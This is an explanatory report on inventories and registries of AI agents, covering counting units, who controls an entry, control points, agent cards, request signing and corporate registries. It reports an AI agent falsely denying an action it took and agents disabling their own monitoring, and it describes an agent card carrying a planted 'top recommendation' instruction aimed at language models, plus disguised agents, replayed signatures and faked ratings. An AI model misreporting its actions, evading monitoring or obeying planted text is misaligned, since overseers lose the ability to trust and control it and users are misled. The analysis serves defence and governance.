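# Inventories of AI agents: what agents declare, what operators record, what scanning finds, and what each can enforce

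## What an inventory of AI agents records, and what it takes to enforce one

An AI agent is software in which a language model, running in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out. The most familiar kind is the coding assistant, which edits files and runs commands. Other agents book travel, sort support tickets or move data between business systems. The organisation that deploys and runs an agent is its operator. An inventory of AI agents is any list of the agents in some setting, such as a company's network or the traffic reaching a website. A registry is an inventory that other systems consult, for example before they give an agent access. Companies want inventories of agents, as they do of laptops and user accounts, because they cannot patch, restrict or take responsibility for software they do not know about.

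In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed three measures: identifiers that show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and which one, real-time monitoring that flags bad behaviour, and activity logs for investigators to read afterwards. All three depend on deployers, the companies that run agents as a service and therefore see all their inputs and outputs. For agents that people run themselves, on rented or private hardware, Chan and colleagues suggested that firms renting out computing power could ask large customers to prove they had visibility measures in place, and that providers of tools and online services could refuse agents without identifiers. The paper did not recommend immediate adoption.

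Official bodies have moved slowly since. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. Three months later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking companies what information an agent's identity should contain. Its paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), left agents from untrusted outside sources for a later project. By then, Microsoft (2025) had already announced Agent 365, a product built around a single registry for all of a customer's agents.

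### How many agents are on this laptop?

Booth and colleagues define agents as systems that can decide and act on their own, with limited human supervision, to achieve complex goals. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and consider a language model on its own to have too little of it to count as an agent. These definitions suit policy papers, but anyone compiling an inventory still has to judge how much supervision counts as limited.

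Canale and Soulis (2026) were building a detector, so *Detecting Shadow AI* defines an agent by criteria a program can be checked against. A program counts as an agent if it reaches a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine; runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. This excludes a plain chat window, which has no such tools, and a maintenance script that runs commands without contacting a model. A home-made script of a few dozen lines can qualify, even though it has no installer or product name.

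Two inventories can define an agent the same way and still count different numbers of them. Canale and Soulis point out that a running agent is often a tree of processes, including a main program, the shells it opens, and its MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol). Agents may also be nested in other products, as when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs as an extension inside another company's editor and reaches its model through a reseller.

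In an invented example, a developer has two user accounts on one laptop, an everyday one and an administrator one. Under the everyday account, Claude Code runs in four project folders, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs in one. Under the administrator account, Claude Code runs in one folder. That makes six sessions, each with a main program, two MCP servers and a shell. The example also assumes that each product needs its own model login under each account where it runs, and that all six sessions share one token for the code repository and one for the ticket system.

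| Unit | How the total arises | One laptop | A hundred such laptops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Claude Code, Cursor | 2 | 2 |
| User + device + agent type | Claude Code under two accounts, Cursor under one | 3 | 300 |
| Credential | three model logins, two shared tokens | 5 | 500 |
| Session | five of Claude Code, one of Cursor | 6 | 600 |
| Running process | six sessions of four processes each | 24 | 2,400 |

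(The last column assumes that each developer has separate tokens.)

Vendors count in different units. According to Microsoft's documentation, its security product Defender makes one entry for each type of agent that a person runs on a machine, so Claude Code in fifteen project folders counts once. By that rule, the hundred laptops yield 300 entries. Microsoft's Agent 365 shows each local agent with a device count and a list of the machines where it was found, according to Cloud Wars, so the same laptops would produce two entries. Rencore's *Microsoft Agent365*, the documentation for a governance tool, describes separate entries for an agent's user account, for each permission, and for each sighting of an unapproved agent on a particular device.

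Totals can differ enormously depending on the unit counted. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reported more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on its customers' devices and nearly 160 million instances of them, or roughly 89,000 per application. Not every AI application is an agent, so neither figure is a count of agents. Even when the unit is fixed, a careless query can inflate the total by counting the same agent repeatedly. Defender's agent table holds several snapshots of each agent over time, so Microsoft tells analysts to select the latest.

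Agents that start other agents make things worse. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent spawns seventeen copies of itself, and those copies consult models from other companies. Is that one agent or eighteen? The three authors list six things that make the question hard:

- copies work as a swarm;
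- models from different makers cooperate;
- an agent's parts can change one by one until nothing original remains;
- some instances live for minutes and others for years;
- a copy may inherit all of an agent's memory or only some of it;
- outsiders can see behaviour but not the goals behind it.

They resolve this by asking what the count is for. If the aim is to find the person who answers for an action, tying every action to some human is enough. They call this thin identity, and under it eighteen copies with one owner cause little trouble. Using the law to reward or punish the agents themselves requires knowing which copies share goals, which they call thick identity.

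Most inventories need only the thin kind, and the sensible unit within it depends on how the entry will be used. An administrator who wants to cut off access needs a list of credentials, one who wants to uninstall software needs a list of devices, and one who wants to ask a colleague what a program is doing needs a list of users. The choice of unit also affects coverage, the share of existing agents that an inventory contains. The company with the hundred laptops above could have both products on its approved list but have recorded only 150 of the 300 combinations of user, device and type. Its coverage would then be 100 per cent counted by product and 50 per cent counted by combination.

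### Who controls the entry

An entry's contents depend on its source. Agent Axiom's *Agent Inventory, Registry, and Sprawl Control* (2026), an online handbook chapter, gives a sample record for an agent that sorts support tickets. It lists the team that owns the agent, its business purpose, its lifecycle stage (in production), what it may do (read and write tickets), the identity it runs under, the separate service account through which it writes tickets, and when a human must approve an action. A scanner could not work out most of that. The entries for local agents in Agent 365's registry have less detail, with a publisher, a device count and the date of the last scan. The sample record, however, doesn't show that anyone has seen the agent running recently.

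One question sorts these records into kinds: who controls the content of the entry?

A record is self-declared if its content comes from the agent and nobody else has checked it. Its reader has to trust whoever controls the agent's software to be honest about what the agent is and does, and to update the declaration every time the agent changes.

An operator-declared record is one that the organisation running the agent makes and maintains. The people who build and deploy agents there must report all of them truthfully, including any "temporary" helper built for one local task. Someone must then keep each agent's owner, permissions and status up to date until the agent is gone.

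A discovered record is based on evidence such as files on a disk or connections to a model provider, and does not depend on what the agent states or what its operator registers. The people searching must look in the right places, often enough, and interpret the traces correctly. They must also report where they did not look, because an unscanned machine and a machine with no agents both produce an empty list.

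A list that others read also depends on an honest host, whatever kind of record it holds. *Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes how a registry can mislead by leaving out a record it holds or by giving different answers to different observers. Signing the records does not prevent either problem.

An agent card is a machine-readable file that publishes an agent's name, abilities and address. The card is self-declared, even if the developer who writes it works for the operator, because visitors get it from the agent's own address, and whoever controls that address and the agent's software can change what visitors read without asking anyone. It would be operator-declared if the operator kept the record somewhere that the agent's software could not alter. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) also classes such cards as self-declared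 and warns that a malicious agent can invent abilities or pose as a reputable service. Even a card written in good faith can be wrong. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) notes that the designers of these declarations meant them for finding agents and routing work to them, and that an agent can declare one ability and exercise another.

A record's classification depends on who controls its text. If a company copies an agent's card into its own registry and maintains the copy there, that copy is an operator-declared record. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a registry that verifies and standardises what an agent submits before publishing it. The published version would no longer be purely self-declared, but it would be only as reliable as the registry's checks.

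The other awkward case is a platform that registers every agent built on it. Agent 365 automatically collects each agent's owner, platform, stage of life and intended users from the platforms it supports, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026). These records are operator-declared, though they look like discovery because nobody fills in a form. The platform's settings register each agent when it is built, a step employees would otherwise forget, so the evidence is not independent of registration. One would expect such a list to be close to complete for the platform and to include nothing outside it. It can still be wrong on details, and Microsoft's own IT department still checks the inventory for accuracy and resolves discrepancies with product teams.

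The test applies to each entry separately, because one list can contain entries of different kinds. Defender's inventory page has one tab for cloud agents and another for local agents that Defender discovered on people's machines. A discovered agent that is missing from the operator's registry is an undeclared agent, which the industry calls a shadow agent.

### From a list to a refusal

Stopping an agent from deleting a customer database requires a control point, which is a place the action must pass through and where it can be refused. This could be a login service that rejects the agent's token, a gateway that drops the request, or an operating system that blocks the program from starting. An inventory is only a table, so if nothing else intervenes, an agent that is about to delete the database will do so even if the inventory omits it or marks it as forbidden.

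NIST's *Architecture and Builds* describes a reference design for corporate networks. It separates core components, which decide on access and enforce the decision, from supporting components, which supply the core components with data and rules. An inventory of agents fits among the supporting components because it supplies data. What it records is therefore enforced only when a control point checks it, or when a person reads it and configures the control point to match.

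The makers of discovery tools leave blocking to other controls. The detector that Canale and Soulis built shows the user a notice to acknowledge but never blocks anything. Microsoft (2026) offers customers a page listing the machines on which OpenClaw, an agent that runs locally, is in use. To stop it, administrators apply policies in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, that block "common ways" in which OpenClaw runs.

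A control point that checks agents against a list still works only on agents that have to pass through it. A gateway on the office network can't check traffic from a laptop on home Wi-Fi unless the company routes that traffic through the office. Chan and colleagues saw the same weakness in their own proposal for online services. If a service turns away agents without identifiers at its programming interface, an agent can use the ordinary website as a person would. They expected convenience to keep many agents on the programming interface. That is plausible for people with nothing to hide, but it offers little reassurance about everyone else.

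The control point must also be able to match each request to an entry, and the choice of unit can make that impossible. Suppose the registry for the laptop described earlier approves Claude Code and forbids Cursor. The code repository receives only a token that all six sessions share, so it can accept or refuse all of them, but it cannot carry out the registry's decision. If an agent uses its owner's personal login, the repository cannot even distinguish the agent from the human. This is why Microsoft wants every agent in an organisation to have its own ID, which access rules can then refer to. An ID that anyone can attach to anything would not help much, and Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies may have to certify identifiers, as certificate authorities already do for websites. Agent Axiom also warns that a registry will look tidy but become partly inaccurate unless someone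 keeps comparing it with the accounts and permissions actually in use.

The rule at the control point determines what happens to an agent that matches no entry. A default-deny rule refuses everything not expressly allowed. Security guidance for agents reported by TechInformed recommends that operators keep a trusted registry and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. Suppose a registry covers 200 of the 300 combinations on the hundred laptops, and each combination has its own credential. If the control point refuses only what someone has listed as forbidden, the 100 unlisted combinations get in. Default deny blocks them, so their owners contact the help desk.

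Default deny exposes gaps in the list, because leaving out an agent that needs access now leads to complaints, whereas before the agent would have got in unnoticed. It also gives people a reason to register their agents. It does not correct wrong entries, so a retired agent that nobody removed from the list still gets in. The rule also has to cover everyone who logs in, because if a service requires only agents to register, an agent with a human's password can still get in. Default deny at one service also has no effect on an agent that never tries to access that service.

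The law seems to deter harm without run-time checks. The threat of a fine keeps a good deal of waste out of rivers, even though nothing physically stops factories from dumping it. Similarly, a company that faces penalties for what unregistered agents do has a motive to register and restrain them, even if nothing checks the register at run time. Chan and colleagues also raise liability as an alternative to turning agents away, in which courts could be more lenient with users whose agents carried identifiers.

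The objection is right that a threatened penalty influences people before they act. But the penalty itself comes afterwards, when the database is already gone, and it falls on a person or a company, so somebody has to work out whose agent it was. In Arbel and colleagues' household story, federal investigators arrive three months after the agents have broken into neighbouring networks. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one named in the logs. Arbel and colleagues add that everyone who uses agents has some reason to prefer that their actions be hard to trace, and that a culprit may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Public registers can help with part of this. The European Union's register of AI systems, for instance, records that a system exists and who provides it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that the register does not constrain what the system does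 at run time.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual legal remedies of monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. He still wants liability, along with visibility. Arbel and colleagues think that penalizing people will not be enough even when an agent is traced to its owner, since the owner often cannot foresee what the agent will do or afford to watch it constantly. They propose a new kind of legal entity, owned by identified humans and run by AI systems. Its contracts and payments would be legally valid only if they carried its digital certificate. A bank would be a control point if it refused to make payments without the certificate.

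## What agents say about themselves, and what a signature adds

A request to a website normally includes a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. This old form of self-declaration is easy to fake because the sender writes it. An agent's developer can enter the name of a well-known crawler or an ordinary browser.

Websites therefore often compare the string with the internet address that the request came from, since some operators publish the address ranges their agents use. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, explain why this check is also unsatisfactory. Many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company publishes the addresses as its own, the agent's operator publishes some of them again, and little connects the operator's list to whoever is renting the machines. A dedicated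 address range is expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

They also point out that an honest agent can have a reason to look like Chrome. It may be controlling Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, and its developer wants pages to display properly. The website uses the same line of text to decide how to lay out the page and to identify who is asking for it.

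### An agent card, field by field

Agent cards have room for much more. Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. Under A2A, an agent that needs help fetches another agent's card from a fixed path on that agent's web server, feeds the text to a language model and decides whether to hand over the task, without a person reading the card. Version 1.0 of the protocol defines fourteen fields and requires eight, according to Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*. Here is part of an invented card for a travel company's refund agent:

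| Field | Content | What a reader can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| name | Harbour Refunds | Nothing, since any card can use this name |
| description | "Settles refunds in a minute with 99.2 per cent accuracy" | Nothing before using the agent |
| supportedInterfaces | an address at harbour-travel.example | Whether anything answers there, and whether the card came from the same domain |
| version | 2.3 | Whether the number has changed since the last visit |
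| skills | find a booking; issue a refund | Whether the agent accepts such a task, by trying it, but not what else it does |
| provider (optional) | Harbour Travel Ltd | Whether such a company exists, but not whether the card is the company's |
| securitySchemes (optional) | login token required | Whether the server refuses a request without a token |
| signatures (optional) | one signature | Whether the text has changed since the holder of the key signed it |

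A reader can check the technical fields fairly well but has to take on trust most of the description and the skills, which are the fields that would persuade someone to choose this agent.

Few public websites have a card, so an inventory of the web's agents compiled from public cards would be very short. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Their search could not reach cards on private networks or at addresses they did not try, so more cards exist than they found.

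Two people then read all 310 cards and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its marketing text included an instruction that the agent "should be the top recommendation". A human would skim past that as advertising, but a language model choosing between agents might follow it. The two readers judged only the wording, and nobody tested whether the 282 benign agents could do what their cards listed.

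Language models can do some of this reading. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, along with 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46 per cent of the harmless cards, so it would make a poor filter. The strongest model caught 97 per cent of the manipulations that the researchers planted in real cards. This kind of screening looks for manipulative or inconsistent text, so it is likely to miss a modest, plausible lie.

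AgentFacts is a format meant to let outsiders vouch for an agent's claims. It belongs to the NANDA Index, a directory project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), the index keeps a signed record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, which points to a longer document stored elsewhere. Authorities that readers already trust are supposed to sign the claims in that document, such as claims about the agent's abilities or audit results. The credentials they issue can expire within five minutes, and an issuer can withdraw one in under a second by updating a status list. By contrast, someone who relies on an A2A card learns of a change only by fetching the card again.

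Those figures describe a design, and several people who helped create AgentFacts also co-wrote the paper. The design also allows agents to sign and host updates to their own documents, so a reader has to check who signed each claim. A claim signed by the agent is self-declared, just as it would be on a plain card.

### Seven per cent of a registry

ERC-8004 is a protocol for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent without review by paying a small transaction fee. The registry then issues a numbered token to the owner's digital wallet. The token can point to a file, stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's services and where to reach them, but the owner can leave the pointer empty and fill it in later.

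In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations made on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, 53 per cent pointed to no file, and 446 batch transactions had created nearly half of all entries. Only 3 per cent of entries on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file and at least one declared service, which works out at roughly 12,000 agents, or 7 per cent of the total. Fewer still may answer a request, because a declared service may not work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations, most with little activity.

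ERC-8004 has a separate registry for feedback, which might help readers pick out the real agents. Its rules stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two blockchains. A single rating can be enough, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating and averages them all. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about minus 155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

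Manipulation appears to be common. The study flagged 74 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 91 per cent on Base as coordinated fakes. On Base, removing those reviewers' feedback left 87 per cent of the rated agents with none. The protocol also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but the researchers found no working deployment of it.

### What thirty developers publish

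Most of those registrations come from obscure sources. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead covers thirty prominent products, selected from 95 candidates, that met its criteria on 31 December 2025. An agent had to be able to act with little supervision, be open to the public, work without programming and handle general tasks. It also had to interest many users or come from a major developer. Twelve of the thirty are chat assistants with tools, five are browser agents and thirteen are platforms for automating business tasks.

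The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documentation, websites, demos and other public material. They gave developers four weeks to send corrections, and four developers made substantive comments. They did not test how the agents behaved, so the Index is mostly a record of what developers choose to publish.

The developers of seven agents publish stable User-Agent strings and address ranges that a website can check. Six agents send requests that look like ordinary Chrome traffic from a home or local connection. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically. At least sixteen of the thirty therefore fall into none of these groups. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI.

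A developer may never have written down how an agent identifies itself, so missing documentation doesn't prove that the agent is disguised. An agent that works inside its owner's browser at home will also look like Chrome even if nobody meant to disguise it. But some developers advertise the resemblance, including Browser Use, which markets its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

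Signing has spread since the Index's cutoff. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, the company now signs some requests from its Google-Agent. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, had taken on the draft by Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google).

The figure of one in thirty also applies only to the products in the Index. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud division was already offering signed requests for agents that use its hosted browser, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025). In *The age of agents*, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, named Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser alongside ChatGPT Agent as the first signed agents it would recognise. These examples don't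 update the count for the thirty products, which would require someone to review them again.

### "This key sent this message"

Request signing uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, while the public key lets anyone check a signature but not make one. An internet standard called RFC 9421 defines how to sign web requests in general, and the draft by Meunier and Major, known as Web Bot Auth, adapts it for automated visitors. It works like this:

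1. The operator publishes its public key in a file on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs selected details of each request. These include the site it is addressing, the web address that leads to the key file, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The request carries three extra lines: the signature, a list of what it covers and the address for finding the key.
4. The receiving site fetches the key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed detail or used a different key.

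A successful check proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed those details. Meunier and Major state that it proves nothing about who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the site should allow the request. Their main aim is to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before. The protocol is not designed to stop an operator with a bad record from abandoning its address and starting again under another one.

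The minimum signature covers the site but not the page or action. Suppose the refund agent's software signs a request to look up prices on an airline's site. Anyone who gets hold of that request can attach its signature to a cancellation request at the same site until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An operator can prevent this by also signing the page address, the type of request and a digest of the content. The draft leaves these optional, partly because a compulsory digest would force agents to delay sending data they would otherwise stream.

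A single key may also represent many people. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and classes the agent as an intermediary, meaning that end users can control it. A shop can tell from a valid signature that a request came through OpenAI's service, but not which customer sent it. If one customer abuses the shop, blocking the key shuts out everyone else who uses the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes losing sight of the user as a general problem with agents. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports one remedy, a scrambled identifier called a hashed user ID, which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. The site presumably still has to trust the agent's provider not to give one person many identifiers.

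### "This statement is true"

If Harbour Travel signs its agent card, readers can tell whether anyone has altered the text since, but the signature does not show that the agent is 99.2 per cent accurate. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make the same point about real cards, noting that a legitimate provider can correctly sign a false list of abilities. Asking the agent is not a substitute for checking either. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

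Other schemes add evidence to the signature. For example, a registry can check that an applicant controls a domain. A common method is to give the applicant a random value to publish in the domain's public records, which only the domain's controller can change, and then look it up. This ties the application to harbour-travel.example at the time of the check. However, a fraudster who buys harbour-refunds.example can pass the same test for that domain, and an intruder who has taken over the real company's records can pass it for harbour-travel.example.

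A credential from a third party shows that a named issuer stands behind a claim. How far the reader can rely on the claim depends on how the issuer checked it. An auditor who ran the refund agent on a thousand old cases has evidence about its accuracy, but one who copied the accuracy figure from Harbour Travel's application form has none. Both can issue credentials with valid signatures, so the reader needs to know the issuer's method as well as its name.

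A registry with a public log records each registration, change or withdrawal as a new entry and never overwrites an old one. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry with such a log. By default, its search considers whether an agent is active, outdated or revoked. The design borrows from registries of ordinary software, which have used signatures for longer. Maven Central, a registry of Java software, requires a signature on every package. Yet Pautsch and colleagues note that hijacked accounts and malicious updates have already damaged trust in software registries. An attacker who hijacks an account and also steals the signing key can make valid signatures. The log still helps investigators work out when the bad version appeared.

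*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, a paper from the China Internet Network Information Center, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, combines most of these measures. It describes a trial of the registration process on Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Qianwen agent platform. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and sends the registry the public one, along with the agent's name, version, address and abilities. The registry checks control of the domain by the random-value method and puts the description into a standard form. It then adds its own suffix to the agent's name, so an agent from abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. It ties that name to the key, the version and two certificates, writes the registration to a public log and publishes the agent's card.

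A visitor can then choose between three levels of checking:

- **Basic** authentication checks both certificates, one from an authority inside the platform and one that outsiders can verify, over an encrypted connection on which both agents prove who they are. An impostor without the private key fails here.
- **Enhanced** authentication also compares the certificate with the public log, which exposes a certificate that someone has quietly replaced.
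- **Advanced** authentication also checks the key against signed records for the domain. This helps if a certificate authority has made a mistake and vouched for the wrong key.

At the highest level, a visitor has strong evidence that it has reached the agent registered under that name, with the key and version on record, but it still doesn't know whether the agent pays refunds correctly. The paper warns that a properly registered agent may produce unsafe output, misuse its tools or break an application's rules. The registry does verify the submitted description in some way, but registration took 58 milliseconds on average, which is too short to test the agent's behavior. The reported tests measured speed and capacity, so they don't show how well the system would withstand someone trying to cheat it.

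### "No other agent exists"

None of these checks can show that a list is complete. Harbour Travel might run ten agents and register one, and every certificate and log entry for that one would be in order. A public log contains only what people submit to it, so even if its host withholds nothing, an unsubmitted agent leaves no gap in the sequence for a reader to notice.

The number of keys also does not give the number of agents. ChatGPT Agent has one published key directory for all its users, while a single operator can publish a hundred directories to appear to be many agents. A total drawn from self-declared records can therefore include too many entries and still miss agents. In ERC-8004, for example, most entries have no declared service behind them, and every agent outside the scheme is missing.

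### Rules, rewards and refusals

The mildest use of a declaration is to ask the visitor to follow rules. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should stay out of, and the visitors' operators decide whether to comply. In the Index, the developers of six agents state that their crawlers respect robots.txt, while sixteen agents have no clear statement about how they behave on websites. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works like a human assistant, and that robots.txt should not restrict it. This argument is somewhat convincing for a single page that the user asked for, but weaker when the agent visits hundreds of pages to answer one question, since no human assistant puts that load on a site.

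Companies that handle traffic between websites and their visitors can penalize bots that break a site's rules. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announces continuing checks on whether bots with a verified identity obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026) reports that bots may lose their verified status if they ignore a site's stated preferences about how its content is used. This threat works on operators who value the status, but not on anonymous agents, which don't have it.

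Signed agents can also get easier access to websites. AWS presents signing as a way to meet fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. But a signature does not guarantee access. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a service that checks the signature at the edge of Akamai's network and then lets the website allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. Cloudflare used to let all verified bots in by default. Help Net Security reports that under the company's new rules, verification establishes only identity, and access depends on the type of bot and the site owner's policy.

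The strictest option is to refuse unsigned requests. Under the draft by Meunier and Major, a site can answer an unsigned request with a "forbidden" message that asks for a signature. This is workable at an interface that only agents use, but on ordinary web pages it would lock out people, whose browsers don't sign requests. It would also lock out some genuine agents, since Google signs only part of its agent traffic and advises sites to keep checking addresses and User-Agent strings. A site that wants to refuse unsigned agents but admit people must first tell them apart, and declarations can't help it identify agents that don't make them.

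A sceptic would say that only compliant operators declare their agents, so the resulting list covers agents that were not much of a worry. Meunier and Major write that their protocol targets honest clients. Declaring an agent can also get it blocked. Between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Most of those AI crawlers collect content, but agents working for a user now face similar treatment. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains have blocked agents on pages with advertisements. In *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's announcement of the new categories, Lee and Becker acknowledge that the advantage of established search companies gives newcomers a reason to be evasive.

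Supporters of refusal reply that it changes the incentive, since an undeclared agent would no longer get in. As a rough model, let *a* be the share of sites that admit an agent if it declares itself, and *q* the share that recognise and refuse it if it hides. If the operator cares only about access, declaring is better when *a* is greater than 1 − *q*. Suppose 60 per cent of sites admit declared agents and 30 per cent catch undeclared ones. Hiding then gets the agent into 70 per cent of sites, so the operator hides it. If detection rises to 50 per cent, hiding gets it into only 50 per cent of sites, and declaring is better. Declaring is also better if detection stays at 30 per cent but 80 per cent of sites admit declared agents.

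So the reply is right only if sites can catch a fair number of undeclared agents and are willing to admit declared ones. A site that blocks both kinds gives operators no reason to declare their agents, and Cloudflare's new default makes this more likely on pages with advertisements. Penalties beyond lost access, such as the lawsuit Amazon threatened, make hiding less attractive to a company with a name and assets. They matter much less to an attacker, who can obtain a new domain, publish a new key and send correctly signed requests the same day. To keep that attacker out, a site would have to refuse every signer it doesn't already know, which would also turn away honest operators on their first visit.

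## Records kept by the organisation that runs the agents

A website has to judge agents it has never dealt with before. A company is better placed with its own agents, because it issues most of the logins they use and can insist on a record first. Suppose that Harbour Travel, the invented company with the refund agent, keeps an internal registry as well as publishing a card for strangers. The agent's entry might look like this:

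| Field | Content | What it is for | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Customer payments team, with a named sponsor | Knowing whom to ask | The sponsor leaves |
| Purpose | Refund cancelled bookings | Judging which permissions it needs | The team gives the agent a second job |
| Permissions | Read bookings, issue refunds up to £200 | Reviewing access | Someone widens them in the booking system and not here |
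| Credentials | Its own identity at the login service, plus a key for the card processor | Cutting the agent off | Nobody lists the key |
| Lifecycle state | In production | Finding agents to retire | The team stops using the agent and tells nobody |

Microsoft splits such a record between two products. Agent 365 holds the registry, and Entra, Microsoft's login service, holds each agent's identity and issues its access tokens. Entra creates these identities from blueprints, which are templates shared by a family of agents. Microsoft gives the example of a company with separate sales assistants for North America, South America, startups and so on. Each assistant has its own identity, but they share a blueprint, so an administrator can disable them all or withdraw a permission from them all in one step.

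### Three ways into the registry

The oldest way to record an agent is to have the responsible team fill in a form. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company's IT department does this for agents that professional developers build. Developers register each new agent in the catalogue that already lists the company's applications, and the department expects the agent to comply with its policies within 14 days. Simple agents that only look up information need no review. If someone fills it in, a form can capture an agent's purpose, which software would struggle to infer.

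The AWS Agent Registry, from Amazon's cloud division, lets operators type in entries by hand or fetch descriptions and tool lists from a running agent or MCP server. AWS described the fetching feature when it announced the preview in April, and made the registry generally available on 31 August (AWS, 2026). Fetched text, like a copied agent card, is no more accurate for being in the registry unless someone checks it against what the agent does.

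Administrators can require approval before other employees can find an entry in AWS's registry. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company that tried the preview, found that entries moved from draft to pending approval to approved. It also found that AWS's permission settings can separate the people who create entries from those who approve them. Without this separation, developers may be able to approve their own agents. AWS presents the registry largely as a catalogue that helps teams reuse what colleagues have built, so rejecting an entry keeps it out of the catalogue but presumably doesn't affect an agent that is already running.

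The second way is automatic registration. According to Microsoft, Agent 365 automatically registers agents built in three of the company's own tools (Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder). Google's Agent Registry does the same for agents deployed on Google's Agent Runtime. But Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* warns that if an agent does not use the A2A protocol, the registry cannot automatically record its address, identity or skills. Its entry then shows little more than that the agent exists. Agents hosted elsewhere still need manual registration.

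The third way is to copy entries from another vendor's platform. In May 2026, Microsoft released a preview of this feature, called registry sync, for agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds. By June it also covered Salesforce and Databricks. An administrator chose a platform and region, entered credentials and pressed a button to copy the entries. Microsoft said scheduled copying would come in a later release.

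When an administrator has to start each copy by hand, a registry is only as current as the last copy. If the administrator does this once a week, an agent that exists for eight hours at a random time that week has an 8 in 168 chance, or about 5 per cent, of being included. The gap between copies matters little for an agent that runs all year, but a lot for one that a developer creates for an afternoon's work.

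The stored credentials were also a risk. For Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asked for a key that could run and delete agents as well as list them. A thief who took the key from the inventory system could have deleted the agents in the inventory.

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced connections that need no stored keys, for supported platforms. It also began giving Entra identities to agents on eleven outside platforms, including those of Salesforce, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and expected to finish the rollout in December. The feature is in preview, and its capabilities vary by platform. An Entra identity matters only when the agent needs access to something that Entra protects, so a Salesforce agent that reads Salesforce records through Salesforce's own login would presumably never need an Entra token.

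Microsoft says that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. This is a vendor's count, and automatic registration means that registering an agent takes little effort. The count does not show how many of the agents are still in use, or how many unregistered agents the same organisations run.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

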